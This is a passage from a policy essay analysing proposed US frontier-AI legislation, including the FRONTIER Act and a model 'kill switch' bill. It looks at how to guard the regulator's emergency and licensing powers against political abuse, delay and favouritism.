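Officials who can stop a product can also use that power to punish a company they dislike. Anthropic's draft bill looks like a response to this risk. Hashim calls the bill the work of a company that "has been targeted by a capricious executive branch". It would protect Anthropic from a hostile Commerce Secretary, but it would protect a reckless competitor equally well.

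All three leading bills place the regulator in the Commerce Department, which also wrote the June letter. Among other proposals, a bill from Representative Ted Lieu would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Moving the power to another department would bring different expertise to the decision, but the president could still fire the official in charge.

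Congress could once have tried to insulate a regulator by limiting the president's power to dismiss its members. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a Supreme Court decision in June 2026 ended such protections for agency officials. The July FRONTIER text would provide little insulation anyway, because the Commerce Secretary would appoint the Under Secretary who licenses verifiers, without Senate confirmation or a fixed term.

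Published criteria are a more promising protection, because they let a developer show that the regulator has treated similar cases differently. Suppose a regulator blocks one company's model at 18 successes and allows another's at 22. If the tests, rule and scores are public, the first company can show a judge both results, and the regulator has to explain what else distinguished the two models. If the threshold is classified or the official merely finds a risk "unacceptable", the company has nothing to compare. Measurement is therefore valuable even if the verdict is mostly judgment, because it limits how far an official can stretch her discretion unnoticed.

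Time limits matter too. A provisional and a final order under the July FRONTIER text could together keep a model off the market for 135 days. Developers launched four new frontier models during the eight-week laboratory trial of 2025. At that rate, nine or ten more would appear during such a suspension, so a company could win its appeal and still lose most of its market. Under an approval system, an official could do the same damage by leaving an application unanswered. A deadline for decisions would help if the testers could finish in time.

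The FRONTIER Act would also make the Secretary's emergency order the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. But the June letter cited a different risk, diversion to foreign military intelligence, so a Secretary who wanted to avoid the hearing could try export law again unless Congress also covered that case.

Favouritism is harder to prevent because it usually takes the form of doing nothing. The July text requires verifiers to refer dangerous models, but *Congress moves at tech pace* points out that it doesn't require the Secretary to act on a referral. The referral duty covers only the largest developers, roughly five companies. American courts will review an order against a company, but since *Heckler v. Chaney* in 1985 they have presumed that they cannot review an agency's decision not to enforce. A company that loses under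 these procedures can get a hearing and review by two levels of court, neither of which is available to people who think the government has let a dangerous model through. Congress could narrow this gap by requiring the Secretary to answer every referral in writing within a few days and to send each answer, with the test results, to the committees that oversee the department.
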